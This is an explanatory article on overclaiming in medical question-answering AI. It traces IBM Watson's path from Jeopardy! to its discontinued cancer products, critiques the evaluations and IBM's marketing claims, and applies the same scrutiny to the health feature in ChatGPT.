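# Overclaiming in medical question-answering AI: the record of IBM Watson and how to test such claims today

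## What IBM's Watson was and what became of it in medicine

IBM built Watson, a computer system that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It later sold a family of products under the same name, including several for medicine. The best-known medical product advised doctors on cancer treatment. IBM had discontinued it by July 2021, and in January 2022 the company agreed to sell much of its health business to an investment firm.

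The quiz-playing Watson was a question-answering system, which is software that takes a question in ordinary language, or a patient's details, and returns an answer or a ranked list of answers rather than documents, as a search engine would. A hospital that buys such a system usually wants clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. Most answer systems now use a large language model, which is trained to predict text using very large amounts of it. Watson had an older and quite different design, which caused some of its trouble in medicine. Much of the rest came from the nature of medical decisions and from overclaiming, which means stating or implying that a system can do more than the evidence at the time shows. Those two causes don't depend on the kind of model used.

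### How the quiz system worked

David Ferrucci, a scientist at IBM, first pitched the idea for Watson in 2006, according to Advisory Board's *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?* (2021), which summarizes New York Times reporting. Ferrucci (2013) recalled that his team worked for almost four years before the *Jeopardy!* match, which took place on January 14, 2011 at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown, New York. The match aired a month later.

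On *Jeopardy!* the host reads a clue, and the first contestant to press a buzzer may answer it. A wrong answer costs the contestant the dollar value of the clue, so a player has to judge whether an answer is good enough to risk. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) described how the program found answers and decided whether to risk them. The team loaded it with encyclopedias, dictionaries, newswire articles and literary works, then added related text from the web. Watson had no connection to the web during play.

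The program began by parsing each clue and looking for the word that names the type of answer wanted. In a clue about a chess maneuver invented in the 1500s to speed up the game, that word is "maneuver" (the answer is castling). The program had to split some clues into parts. To determine which of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States lies farthest north, for example, it had to find the four before it could compare them.

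Next, Watson generated candidate answers. It ran queries drawn from the clue through several search engines and databases, then pulled names, titles and phrases out of the results. Breadth mattered more than accuracy here, because no later step could recover a right answer that the search had missed. The team tuned this stage until the top 250 candidates included the right answer for about 85 percent of questions. A quick filter then cut several hundred candidates to roughly 100.

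To gather evidence for each remaining candidate, the program searched again with the candidate added to the words of the clue, and more than 50 components scored the results. For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974," one passage reported that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. Components that counted matching words gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score because both names appear in the passage. A component that compared grammatical structure scored Nixon higher because the clue asks who received the pardon. Other components checked places and dates. For a clue about a man who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Thoreau could be ruled out because he was born in 1817, which left Cervantes.

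Finally, the program merged duplicates, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and ranked the candidates by confidence, an estimate of the probability that each was right. A statistical model weighted each score, using weights learned from past questions with known answers. When a clue asked which country shares Chile's longest land border, simple search scores favored Bolivia because newspapers had written so much about a border dispute. Geographic evidence and better-matching passages moved Argentina, the right answer, to the top.

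Watson used its confidence score to decide whether to buzz. Suppose two systems would each get 40 percent of clues right if they answered all of them. If one has perfect confidence scores, it can answer only the half it is most confident about and get 80 percent of those right. If the other's scores carry no information, it will be right 40 percent of the time however few clues it attempts. By 2010 Ferrucci and colleagues reported about 85 percent precision with 70 percent of clues attempted, or about 60 correct answers per 100 clues. An older IBM system, after four weeks of adaptation, had got 13 percent right when it answered every clue. Human winners of the show typically got to answer 40 to 50 percent of the clues and were right on 85 to 95 percent of those.

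These were strong results, and the team had measured them properly, on more than 2,000 clues that the program had not seen. Testing a system on cases that played no part in building it, under conditions like those of its intended use, is called validation. The team also had some evidence that the design would work on other material. In 2008 it applied the program to questions from a standard research contest for question-answering systems. Accuracy was about 35 percent at first and rose above 60 percent after the team added components from older systems and retrained the ranking step. IBM therefore had a technical reason to expect that Watson could move to a new field. However, the questions in both the contest and the quiz could be answered with short facts that some document in the collection contained.

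### Why a treatment decision is not a quiz clue

*WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017), a paper by IBM researchers, distinguishes "factoid" questions, whose answers some document states more or less outright, from questions about a scenario. In its example of a scenario, a 32-year-old woman has type 1 diabetes and progressive kidney failure. Her hemoglobin is 9 grams per deciliter, and her red blood cells look normal in size and color under the microscope. The task is to identify the problem.

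No document discusses this woman, so answering takes several steps. Her low hemoglobin means anemia, and her normal-sized red cells narrow it to one type. A lack of erythropoietin, a hormone that the body needs to make red cells, causes this type. The kidneys produce erythropoietin, and hers are failing. The original Watson, the quiz system, might have found the fact behind each step. But it would have taken the whole description as a single question and looked for passages that resembled it, and irrelevant details in a long description could lower the right answer's score.

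Even so, that question comes from an exam and has one correct answer, while treatment decisions often have none that everyone accepts. The health news site STAT investigated IBM's cancer adviser in September 2017 and reported that doctors who look at the same patient often disagree, most of all about what to try after a first treatment has failed, where the evidence is thin. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reprints the findings. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, from June 2015, reports that for some decisions lung cancer specialists make, neither journal articles nor guidelines contain the right answer yet, and the only way to find it is to watch doctors practice.

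Every test needs a reference standard, the judgment or outcome it treats as correct. A quiz comes with one, but anyone testing a system that recommends cancer treatments has to choose one. It could be a published guideline, the opinion of one hospital's specialists, or what later happened to the patients. These can disagree, so a system that scores well against one may score badly against another.

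Errors also vary more in severity in medicine than in a quiz. On *Jeopardy!* every wrong answer to a $400 clue loses $400. In medicine, sending a healthy person for an unnecessary check is usually a nuisance, while under-triage, advising less urgent care than the patient needs, can kill. An average score hides this difference. Watson was also freer to pass than a medical adviser is, since it could stay silent on 30 percent of clues and still win. A medical adviser can abstain too, but the cases it skips are likely to be the ones on which the doctor most wanted help.

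IBM's medical staff knew about several of these limits early. *Clinical Decision Support* (Kohn, 2012), a slide presentation by a chief medical scientist at IBM Research, listed the constraints the quiz had imposed on the system: English only, fixed content, an answer within three seconds, and a need for training data in the form of past questions with their answers. The need for training data is the hardest to get around, because decades of broadcasts had left a huge archive of clues with agreed answers and cancer medicine has nothing comparable. It was easy to change how many answers Watson showed. It gave a single answer on the show, but *IBM's Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (Popular Science, 2011) reported that IBM meant it to show doctors the less likely possibilities as well.

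### The first medical tests

Ferrucci and his colleagues published their first medical evaluation of Watson in *Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!* (2013). William Hersh, who studies information retrieval in medicine, reported and criticized the results in *What is a Thinking Informatician to Think of IBM's Watson?* (Informatics Professor, 2013). Ferrucci's team gave Watson several reference works on internal medicine and trained it further on 5,000 questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a contest much like *Jeopardy!* that the American College of Physicians runs for medical trainees. One sample question was which gene's mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease (the answer is APC).

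The test used 188 further questions that the system had not seen. Its main measure was recall in the top ten, the share of questions for which the right answer appeared among Watson's first ten. Full adaptation raised this score from 0.49 to 0.77. Still, the fully adapted system's top ten did not include the right answer for about 43 of the 188 questions, and a right answer in tenth place counted as much as one in first.

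Hersh criticized the paper for comparing Watson with no other system, printing none of the 188 test questions, and not checking whether doctors who used Watson learned something new or decided differently. When he typed the paper's three sample questions into Google, the top result contained the answer each time. Three questions are far too few to show that Google would have matched Watson on the rest, but IBM was responsible for running that comparison, and it would have taken little work. Testing with doctors takes more work, but a hospital can do a partial test called silent running, in which the system runs on live cases without its answers being shown to those treating the patients.

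The questions in this test were also factoid questions, similar in form to those IBM had built the system to answer. Lally and colleagues later ran a test closer to medicine, using 500 unseen questions from commercial exam-preparation material. Each question described a patient and offered about five choices.

| System | All 500 questions | The 156 diagnosis questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text search | 30.6% | 41.0% |
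| Watson, adapted for medicine | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% |

Guessing would have scored 19.8 percent on the full set. WatsonPaths was a research system that broke the patient description into pieces, asked Watson a series of small questions ("What does type 1 diabetes mellitus cause?") and combined the answers in a graph of causes and findings. It beat Watson alone, which supports the researchers' diagnosis of the problem, but it still got more than half of the questions wrong. These figures cannot be compared with the 0.77, because that test allowed ten attempts at an open question and this one allowed a single choice from a short list. Neither test measured how good IBM's cancer adviser was, because that product reached its recommendations by a different method.

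### Clinical notes, and a warning

An exam question gives a patient's story in one edited paragraph, while a hospital record can run to hundreds of pages. Lynda Chin, who led the Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, told STAT in an interview reprinted by Scientific American that her team had spent countless hours on the acronyms, shorthand, mistakes and differing writing styles in doctors' notes. She said nobody had expected it to be so hard to get a machine to read a patient's record. Advisory Board noted that the hospital had also just changed its electronic record system and that Watson struggled with the new one. At the Cleveland Clinic, the physician Neil Mehta was training a separate version of Watson to condense records into what a doctor could use. "We are not there yet," he told IEEE Spectrum in 2015.

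Before WatsonPaths could reason about a patient, it had to pick out the findings, diseases, tests and treatments in the text, along with words that qualify or negate them. Lally and colleagues report that on unseen exam scenarios, 71 percent of what it extracted was correct, and it found 65 percent of what was there. Those scenarios were well-edited prose, so it would presumably have done worse on real notes. Even small misses matter, because a program that overlooks the "no" in "no history of heart failure" will reason as if the patient has had heart failure.

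Around the time of the quiz victory, Ferrucci reportedly warned others at IBM that his team had built Watson to identify word patterns and predict correct answers to questions, and that it was not a general-purpose question-answering system ready for commercial use. According to Advisory Board's summary, he said nobody listened because "it wasn't the marketing message." He left IBM the following year. Martin Kohn, who had written the 2012 slides, recalled advising IBM to start with narrow demonstrations, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug, instead of recommending cancer treatments. He said he was told that he did not understand.

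Both men were speaking a decade later, when the outcome was known and each had reason to distance himself from it. Their writing from the time only partly supports their accounts. Ferrucci and colleagues stated in 2010 that the quiz challenge left other aspects of question answering open, and Kohn's slides set out the constraints plainly. But the 2010 paper also named health care among the fields the technology could serve, and mentioned that the team had begun adapting it to medicine. IBM's scientists do not seem to have thought medicine out of reach, but they thought that getting from the quiz to the clinic would take a great deal of work, yet IBM's advertising started the day after the broadcast.

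### Four products with one name

Eric Brown, a research director on the Watson project, described Watson to IEEE Spectrum as a collection of technologies that IBM combined differently for each use, though people often write about "Watson" in medicine as if it were one machine. A buyer can therefore learn little about one of the medical products from a result for another.

MD Anderson and IBM built the Oncology Expert Advisor to read patients' records and the scientific literature and recommend treatments. It never entered patient care, and the hospital shelved it after spending more than $60 million.

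Watson for Oncology was IBM's own commercial treatment adviser, trained by doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. IBM began selling it in 2014. A nurse or doctor entered the patient's details, by hand if the hospital had not linked the product to its records, and pressed a button labeled "Ask Watson". The screen then showed treatments in green (recommended), orange (alternatives) and red (not recommended), with supporting articles. According to STAT's investigation, in Scientific American, the recommendations came from the New York doctors' training and the literature search only supplied background, although someone who remembered the quiz show would naturally assume that the program had found its recommendations in the articles. Such a product can be trained on records of real patients or on synthetic cases, which describe invented patients and are written to train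 or test a system.

In September 2017 more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, and they paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. The system covered few cancers. An IBM spokeswoman told Fortune (2017) that June that Watson had been trained on six types and that eight more would follow by December, and STAT counted seven in September. Most of the published research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which the system's recommendation matches the doctors' choice. In many studies those doctors sat on a tumor board, or multidisciplinary team, a group of specialists who meet to agree on a cancer patient's treatment.

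IBM also sold two other cancer tools, which MPO (2016) listed alongside Watson for Oncology as separate services in one package of employee health benefits. Watson for Genomics helped doctors interpret genetic data from a patient's cancer, and Watson for Clinical Trial Matching looked for clinical trials that a patient might join. The laboratory company Quest Diagnostics began offering the genomics tool across the United States in October 2016 (Fortune, 2016). Doctors had used it for more than 2,700 veterans by July 2018, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA and IBM Watson Health Extend Partnership to Support Veterans With Cancer* (2018).

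The two treatment advisers are the easiest to confuse, because both dealt with cancer, came out of partnerships with famous hospitals, and had the Watson name. After the Houston project collapsed, IBM told STAT, correctly, that Chin's work had been separate from Watson for Oncology. The money lost at MD Anderson is evidence about how the hospital and IBM ran the project, but it isn't direct evidence about the quality of the advice that Watson for Oncology gave elsewhere.

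### From the quiz show to the sale

IBM launched Watson Health in 2015 as a business for its medical products and bought other companies to supply it with data. The largest purchase that Fortune mentioned was Truven Health, for $2.6 billion in 2016. Advisory Board reports that one of the cancer products, Watson for Genomics, ended in 2020. It also lists Watson for Oncology as discontinued but gives no date, so we can say only that IBM had stopped offering it by July 2021.

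On January 21, 2022, IBM and the investment firm Francisco Partners announced that Francisco Partners had agreed to acquire health care data and analytics assets from Watson Health (Francisco Partners, 2022). The companies did not disclose the price, but Ridley, in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, gives a reported figure of more than $1 billion. The companies' joint statement lists databases, a drug and clinical reference product and medical imaging software among the assets, but does not mention Watson for Oncology or Watson for Genomics. IBM kept the core Watson technology and continued to sell it to other industries.

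| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | Watson wins its *Jeopardy!* match; the broadcast follows in February | Ferrucci |
| About 2012 | Memorial Sloan Kettering, MD Anderson, the Cleveland Clinic and the insurer WellPoint start work on medical versions | IEEE Spectrum |
| 2013 | IBM's team publishes its test on doctors' quiz questions | Informatics Professor |
| 2014 | IBM begins to sell Watson for Oncology | Scientific American |
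| 2015 | IBM launches Watson Health | Advisory Board |
| 2016 | IBM buys Truven Health | Fortune |
| By February 2017 | MD Anderson ends its partnership with IBM | Scientific American |
| 2020 | IBM discontinues Watson for Genomics | Advisory Board |
| By July 2021 | IBM has discontinued Watson for Oncology | Advisory Board |
| January 2022 | IBM agrees to sell Watson Health's data and analytics assets | Francisco Partners |

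## Stating the claim and checking it against the evidence

In an undated blog post, a deputy chief health officer at IBM Watson Health wrote that Watson could be "a trusted, qualified resource" for the team looking after a patient. No test could prove that wrong, because it would be true of a product that merely found relevant articles as well as one that chose better treatments than specialists do.

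A buyer can make such a statement testable by asking for seven details: for which patients, used by whom, with what inputs, doing what task, how well, compared with what, and with what effect on health. The type of patient matters because a system may advise well on a first treatment and badly on a cancer that has returned. The user matters because a specialist can reject a bad suggestion that a general doctor might follow. "Helping with treatment" can mean finding articles, listing options or choosing one, and these tasks need different tests. An accurate system can still have no effect on a patient's health if the doctor had already reached the same answer.

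In 2017 IBM executives said that Watson for Oncology was saving doctors time and ensuring that patients got top-quality care, according to the STAT investigation in Scientific American. The part about quality might become:

*When oncologists at community hospitals choose a first treatment for adults with newly diagnosed colon cancer, and a nurse enters the details from the record, those who use Watson for Oncology give the treatment that national guidelines recommend to 90 percent of patients. Similar oncologists without it do so for 80 percent. Fewer of the first group's patients die within three years.*

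IBM never claimed this, and the numbers are invented. Writing such a sentence shows the buyer what to ask the seller for. It also makes explicit the choices that the phrase "top-quality care" leaves out, such as whether national guidelines are the right reference standard.

In September 2017, a buyer could have filled in the patients, users, inputs and task for Watson for Oncology, though the answers would have differed between hospitals. The system covered seven cancers. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details for oncologists, while a hospital in Mongolia used the system without any cancer specialists. Most of the evidence on how well it worked came from concordance studies, which had no comparison group of doctors treating patients without it. There was no evidence about its effect on patients' health. IBM said it was pursuing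 studies of the effect on doctors and patients, but it had completed none.

One case at Jupiter shows the difference between a sound answer and a useful one. For a 73-year-old with lung cancer, Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already chosen. Sujal Shah, one of the oncologists, said the accompanying articles made him more confident, but he learned nothing new from the system. His added confidence may have some value, but it isn't evidence that the patient did better. Any estimate of time saved also has to subtract the nurse's 90 minutes.

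### IBM's claims and the record

Much of what is known about how people inside IBM viewed the product comes from two slide presentations that Andrew Norden, an oncologist and IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, gave in June and July 2017. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes portions of both. The slides, which Watson Health's management had seen, called the system's recommendations "often inaccurate".

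The public claims came from several kinds of speaker. *Watch IBM Watson Suggest Treatments for a Cancer Patient* (Hackett, 2016) reports that Rob Merkel, who led IBM Watson's health care business, gave a figure for the number of hospitals during a stage demonstration. BioWorld's undated article *Watson Health uses ASCO as springboard in oncology sector* gives a lower figure, also from IBM. The phrase "worldwide consultation" came from a customer.

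| Claim | Record | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Watson could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care (an IBM sales representative) | The system created no new knowledge; its recommendations came from doctors' training (Scientific American) | A treatment that the system proposed first and a study then found to help patients |
| It was "a worldwide consultation" (a chest cancer specialist at Jupiter, on what patients hear) | Doctors at one New York hospital determined the recommendations (Scientific American) | Recommendations from specialists in many countries, tested in those countries |
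| Doctors would revolt if IBM took it away (Deborah DiSanzo, head of Watson Health, June 2017) | A Jupiter doctor told IBM "We bought it for marketing" and that the hospital couldn't use it for most cases (STAT) | Records of how often doctors open it and then change a plan |
| "About 100 hospitals are using this technology right now" (Merkel, November 2016) | More than 55 cancer centers used the oncology product (BioWorld); more than 50 hospitals had agreements in September 2017 (Scientific American) | A dated list of hospitals for each product, with patient numbers |
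| Watson for Oncology was "going fabulously" (John Kelly, IBM senior vice president, April 2018) | The previous summer's slides reported unsafe advice and harsh comments from customers (STAT) | Results for the current version, including its errors |

Some rows are more damaging than others. One angry doctor can't show that no doctor would have missed the product, and several hospitals in Asia praised it on the record. DiSanzo's remark doesn't show that most doctors would have missed it, either. Merkel may have meant "this technology" to include Watson's other cancer tools, in which case the figure was correct but didn't describe this product specifically. The claim about new approaches is the worst, because it could not have been true given how the product worked.

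### How the product came to seem more capable than it was

IBM used the Watson name for different products, so an answer about one could be mistaken for an answer about another. When STAT asked DiSanzo whether relying on a single hospital biased the cancer adviser's recommendations, she replied that the sheer amount of data removed the bias. IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. A buyer who heard her answer would have been misled about the cancer adviser.

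The prestige of Memorial Sloan Kettering had a similar effect. Nigam Shah, who teaches biomedical data science at Stanford, told STAT that people mistook the advice for the consensus of the whole hospital when only a small group of its doctors stood behind it. The hospital's spokeswoman said the tool was "not equivalent to the cancer care delivered at MSK". One hospital's purchase probably also encouraged others. If a hospital buys a famous product for its own marketing, as the Jupiter doctor said, it adds to the seller's customer count, which the next hospital may take as a sign that the product works.

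IBM's staff also disagreed about whether Watson already had some abilities. The sales representative spoke as if it could already find new approaches. Executives told STAT in 2017 that the system needed more data on real patients before it could find patterns and suggest cutting-edge treatments. Norden called such automatic suggestions a "goal". IBM executives also told STAT that the system would cover 12 cancers by the end of the year. A hospital that treated that number as settled would have planned for cancers the system couldn't yet handle.

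Science-Based Medicine's *IBM Watson versus cancer* describes the early coverage as overwhelmingly positive, with little examination of whether Watson could improve patients' outcomes. Hackett's article for Fortune opened by contrasting human doctors, who can't read the whole medical literature, with a machine that can. The patient in the demonstration was hypothetical. The article's headline first had Watson "select" treatments, but the magazine changed the verb to "suggest" the next morning.

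### Why IBM put off a rigorous study

IBM told STAT that specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated Watson for Oncology before hospitals began using it. Those specialists worked for the institution that trained the system, and their approval couldn't show how well it would work for other doctors' patients. By September 2017, IBM had been selling the product for three years, but STAT could find no independent study of whether it delivered what IBM promised. STAT reported that the lack of independent study was deliberate.

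Norden's presentation of June 26, 2017 explains the reluctance. Norden warned that sophisticated customers would want strong evidence of better compliance with guidelines, lower costs and improved quality, from studies that follow patients forward in time, but advised against looking for that evidence yet. According to STAT, Norden said a rigorous study at that point "could be embarrassing at best and have serious adverse business consequences at worst."

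The reasoning makes commercial sense, so buyers can expect to meet it again. Before a product goes on sale, the developer can use a poor result to improve it. Once hospitals are paying, a poor result gives them a reason to leave, while a good one only confirms what the company has already advertised. Outside the company, Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor who has written a book on AI in health care, made the same point to STAT. Choi said that regulators in South Korea and the United States didn't require a trial, and that a marginal benefit would have been very bad news for IBM. One Danish hospital did decide not to buy after its own comparison showed low agreement with its doctors.

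The warning can be read more generously, since Norden also proposed repairs, such as setting the number of training cases with a statistician's help or building the advice on standard guidelines, and it is reasonable to repair a system before testing it formally. But IBM kept selling the system in the meantime to customers who didn't have the slides.

A buyer can reverse the incentive by agreeing on the study with the seller before signing the contract. The agreement should specify the main measure and who will run the analysis, and require publication whatever the result. A seller who expects a good result loses little by accepting these terms.

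### The parachute argument

Norden argued that IBM should not have had to run a clinical trial before selling Watson. He told STAT that many accepted medical practices are not backed by a randomized controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. He said nobody had run one on parachutes for paratroopers either, because their value is obvious, and he thought it equally obvious that doctors should have the best information when they make decisions.

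He was right about medicine, but the parachute comparison doesn't fit Watson. People who jump from aircraft without a parachute almost always die, so the benefit of having one is huge and immediately visible. A cancer patient whose oncologist doesn't use Watson is still treated by an oncologist, so any gain comes from the difference between two treatment plans that may both be reasonable. That gain could take years to appear, and a doctor watching one patient at a time would be unlikely to notice such a small difference, which is why trials are needed.

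Norden's own slides also count against him. They said the system, as then designed, was "unlikely to impact" guideline compliance, costs or quality. The parachute remark appeared in print a little over two months later. The two statements can be reconciled, since the remark defends a general idea and the slides assess a particular product, but hospitals were paying for the product. Nobody had established whether it gave doctors the best information. Nor could anyone assume it was harmless, because the slides included a recommendation of a drug that could have caused fatal bleeding in the patient described. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendation came from system testing and didn't involve a real patient.

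The argument is stronger where the alternative is poor. At UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, generalists with little or no cancer training would otherwise have chosen the treatments. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson program at a Thai hospital and whose company owned most of UB Songdo, called the system incredibly beneficial there. He may well have been right, and withholding it from half the patients for a trial might have been hard to justify. But doctors there followed its suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time, so they were unlikely to catch a wrong one. The hospital could have asked outside oncologists to review a sample of the recommendations, or compared patients' results before and after it introduced the system.

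Some doctors saw no reason to wait for more research. Uhn Lee, who ran the Watson program at Gil Medical Center in South Korea, argued that AI would inevitably enter every field of medicine, so hospitals might as well start early. That may be a good reason to gain experience with AI, but it doesn't favor any particular product. A hospital can also gain that experience by running a system silently, so that untested advice doesn't reach patients. Lee also reported benefits that had little to do with better recommendations. Patients took home a packet of treatment options and articles, and junior doctors could use the data on the screen to challenge their seniors. A hospital could easily test these claims too, by asking patients what they understood or counting how often a junior doctor's objection changed the plan.

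Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, wanted proof of safety and efficacy before any use on patients. The parachute argument shows that this proof needn't always be a randomized trial, but it doesn't justify three years of sales without any independent study.

### IBM's defense

IBM responded to STAT's 2017 investigation on the day it appeared with a fact sheet, "Watson and Cancer: Get the Facts", which highlighted feedback on the product, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM publishes ‘Get the Facts’ webpage after STAT investigation*. IBM also told STAT that it had presented data at industry gatherings and in peer-reviewed journals. STAT found only conference abstracts on Watson for Oncology, and all but one came from paying customers or listed IBM staff among the authors.

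After the slides became public in 2018, IBM said that it had learned from clients' feedback and new evidence. It pointed to 11 software releases in the past year, which had added national guidelines for several cancers, and to 230 hospitals using the product. The releases are the most substantial part of the defense, since Norden had suggested using guidelines and faults found in mid-2017 may have been fixed a year later. But a count of releases can't show that the faults were fixed. To show that, IBM would have needed to run the old and new versions on the same unseen cases and publish both results.

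That August, The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or shrunk their Watson cancer projects, according to Healthcare IT News' *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage*. Kelly, whom the newspaper had interviewed, replied in IBM's *Setting the Record Straight* (2018) that such stories "distort and ignore facts". In a part of his reply quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories*, he agreed that IBM had made a big bet on health care. He said this was mainly because AI could make a big difference in solving medical problems. That is a reason to invest in the field, but it isn't evidence that Watson for Oncology had improved anyone's treatment.

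### A current claim: the health feature in ChatGPT

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced a separate health space for a small group of users in January (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). On July 23, it opened a redesigned version to adults in the United States (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Users can connect their medical records and data from Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health and fitness data, and ChatGPT can then draw on these in any conversation. At the start of December 2026, the most recent version of the claim was on OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, and the feature was also reaching Android phones and desktop computers.

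OpenAI states clearly that Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and that people with urgent symptoms should seek help at once. The July announcement adds that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that connected records may be out of date, for instance by listing a drug the patient no longer takes. OpenAI also supplies more evidence than IBM did. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) describes a comparison in which physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the model for free users, above the physicians' on every criterion.

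| Part of the claim | What OpenAI states | What its announcements leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | U.S. users, adults only at launch | Results by age or illness |
| User | The person whose records they are | What people do after reading an answer |
| Inputs | Medical records, phone and wearable data, the user's own words | How often missing or outdated records spoil an answer |
| Task | Explain and compare results, summarize changes, prepare for appointments, recognize when someone may need care | Where explaining a worrying result ends and diagnosis begins |
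| How well | Higher scores than older models; a 71 percent fall in responses flagged for possible factual problems | How many responses still have problems, since 71 percent is a relative figure |
| Compared with what | Older models and physicians' written answers | People who use a search engine or call their clinic |
| Effect on health | Support for care from professionals | Any measured change in health |

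The July announcement says that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports this. Adjusted for answer length, GPT-5.5 scored 51.8 out of 100 and the three GPT-5.6 models scored between 55.7 and 60.5. But that test covers clinicians' uses of AI, and the feature is for the public. On the broader HealthBench, the GPT-5.6 models scored between 55.8 and 57.0, about the same as GPT-5.5's 56.5. OpenAI considers HealthBench nearly exhausted as a measure of the best models and says the professional version predicts its other internal results better, but neither test measures what a patient understood or did.

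A testable form of the claim might be that *adults who connect their records and ask ChatGPT about a new blood test explain the result correctly more often than adults who see only the hospital's website, and that those who need care are at least as likely to arrange it in time.* OpenAI hasn't claimed that. In its July post, it wrote about helping people feel more informed and ask better questions, and in June it described advanced AI improving human health as a hope for the future. It went further in its January announcement, promising "support that people can trust". That trust is justified only if the answers are reliable when people act on them, including when under-triage would be dangerous.

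The ChatGPT brand needs the same care as Watson's because it covers more than one product. OpenAI sells separate products to health professionals, and its *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* (November 2026) advertises improved clinical answers for one of them. Evidence for that product shouldn't count for the public one unless the model, the inputs and the task are the same. The model behind the public feature has also changed. The July announcement cites GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones, but according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company began moving ordinary chats to GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol in October. The newer models may well be better, but a buyer should ask for results from the model now in use.

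Even the promises about data have changed. In July, OpenAI said it would not train its models on conversations that used connected health data, whatever the user's settings, and that promise was still on its help page in early November. By December, the promise on the page covered only the synced data itself. OpenAI may now train on the conversations unless the user turns a setting off. Anyone who checks a claim about such a product should save a dated copy of the page and record which model was running at the time.

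## Finding out what the system learned from

Scientific American reported that Watson for Oncology's recommendations came from doctors at a single hospital, and that its training didn't teach it which patients had lived longer. Robert Garrett, who ran a group of New Jersey hospitals that used a version of the system, believed its database recorded which treatments doctors around the world gave for colon cancer and which had worked best. A customer who believed this would trust the product for the wrong reasons and wouldn't know which answers to doubt.

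### How Watson for Oncology chose a treatment

The system described each patient by a list of attributes. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), some of whom worked for IBM, report in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* that the breast cancer list had 270 attributes, including family history, other illnesses, tumor features, earlier treatments and how well the major organs worked.

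Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering then taught the system with training cases, which are descriptions of patients paired with the treatment each should get. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019), another paper co-written by IBM staff, describes the process for breast cancer, which took more than 550 cases. The system proposed treatments, the doctors scored them, and the scores went back into the system.

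When a hospital entered a new patient, the program used the patient's relevant attributes and its training to sort treatments into green, orange and red. Green meant the approach that Memorial Sloan Kettering preferred. IBM didn't publish how the program weighed the attributes, so outsiders can't reconstruct this step more exactly. A systematic review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, classes the product as a knowledge base curated by experts, with limited machine learning.

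The literature search drew on a library that *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine* puts at nearly 15 million pages by December 2015, with about 10,000 new articles a month. But the search only supplied background after the choice had been made.

Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon at Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea, found that Watson recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only when it had. To support the recommendation, Watson showed him a real study in which the drug worked, but the patients in that study had cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes.

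The New York doctors may have had a good reason for the recommendation, perhaps some other feature of the tumor. Kang had no way to find out. An IBM blog post said Watson gave doctors "the rationale and supporting evidence for each approach", but Kang got an article the program had found after the fact.

### Whose judgment it was

In 2017 reporters watched five IBM engineers and three Memorial Sloan Kettering oncologists train the system on bladder cancer. The group was deciding what Watson should recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, said it was hard to know whether an option belonged in green, Watson's color for recommended treatments, when there was no evidence for it. Scientific American reported that they had to choose anyway and then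 went on to the next scenario.

Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the result "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that long experience is the next best thing to a randomized trial, and that doctors who rarely see a given cancer should be able to draw on it. That is a fair argument for consulting a specialist, but a doctor can ask a specialist whether the advice rests on a trial or a hunch, and a green label doesn't show this. A buyer can ask the seller to mark which recommendations rest on trials and which on the trainers' opinion.

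McNamara's data contain a slight sign of Memorial Sloan Kettering's preferences. One of the three breast cancer specialists had worked there five years earlier, and she chose Watson's green option in 84 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for the others. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance.

Norden's slides from July 2017 are stronger evidence. STAT reported that they described the hospital's recommendations as departing from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a widely used American reference, and sometimes reflecting an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". His example was the drug recommended for a bleeding patient.

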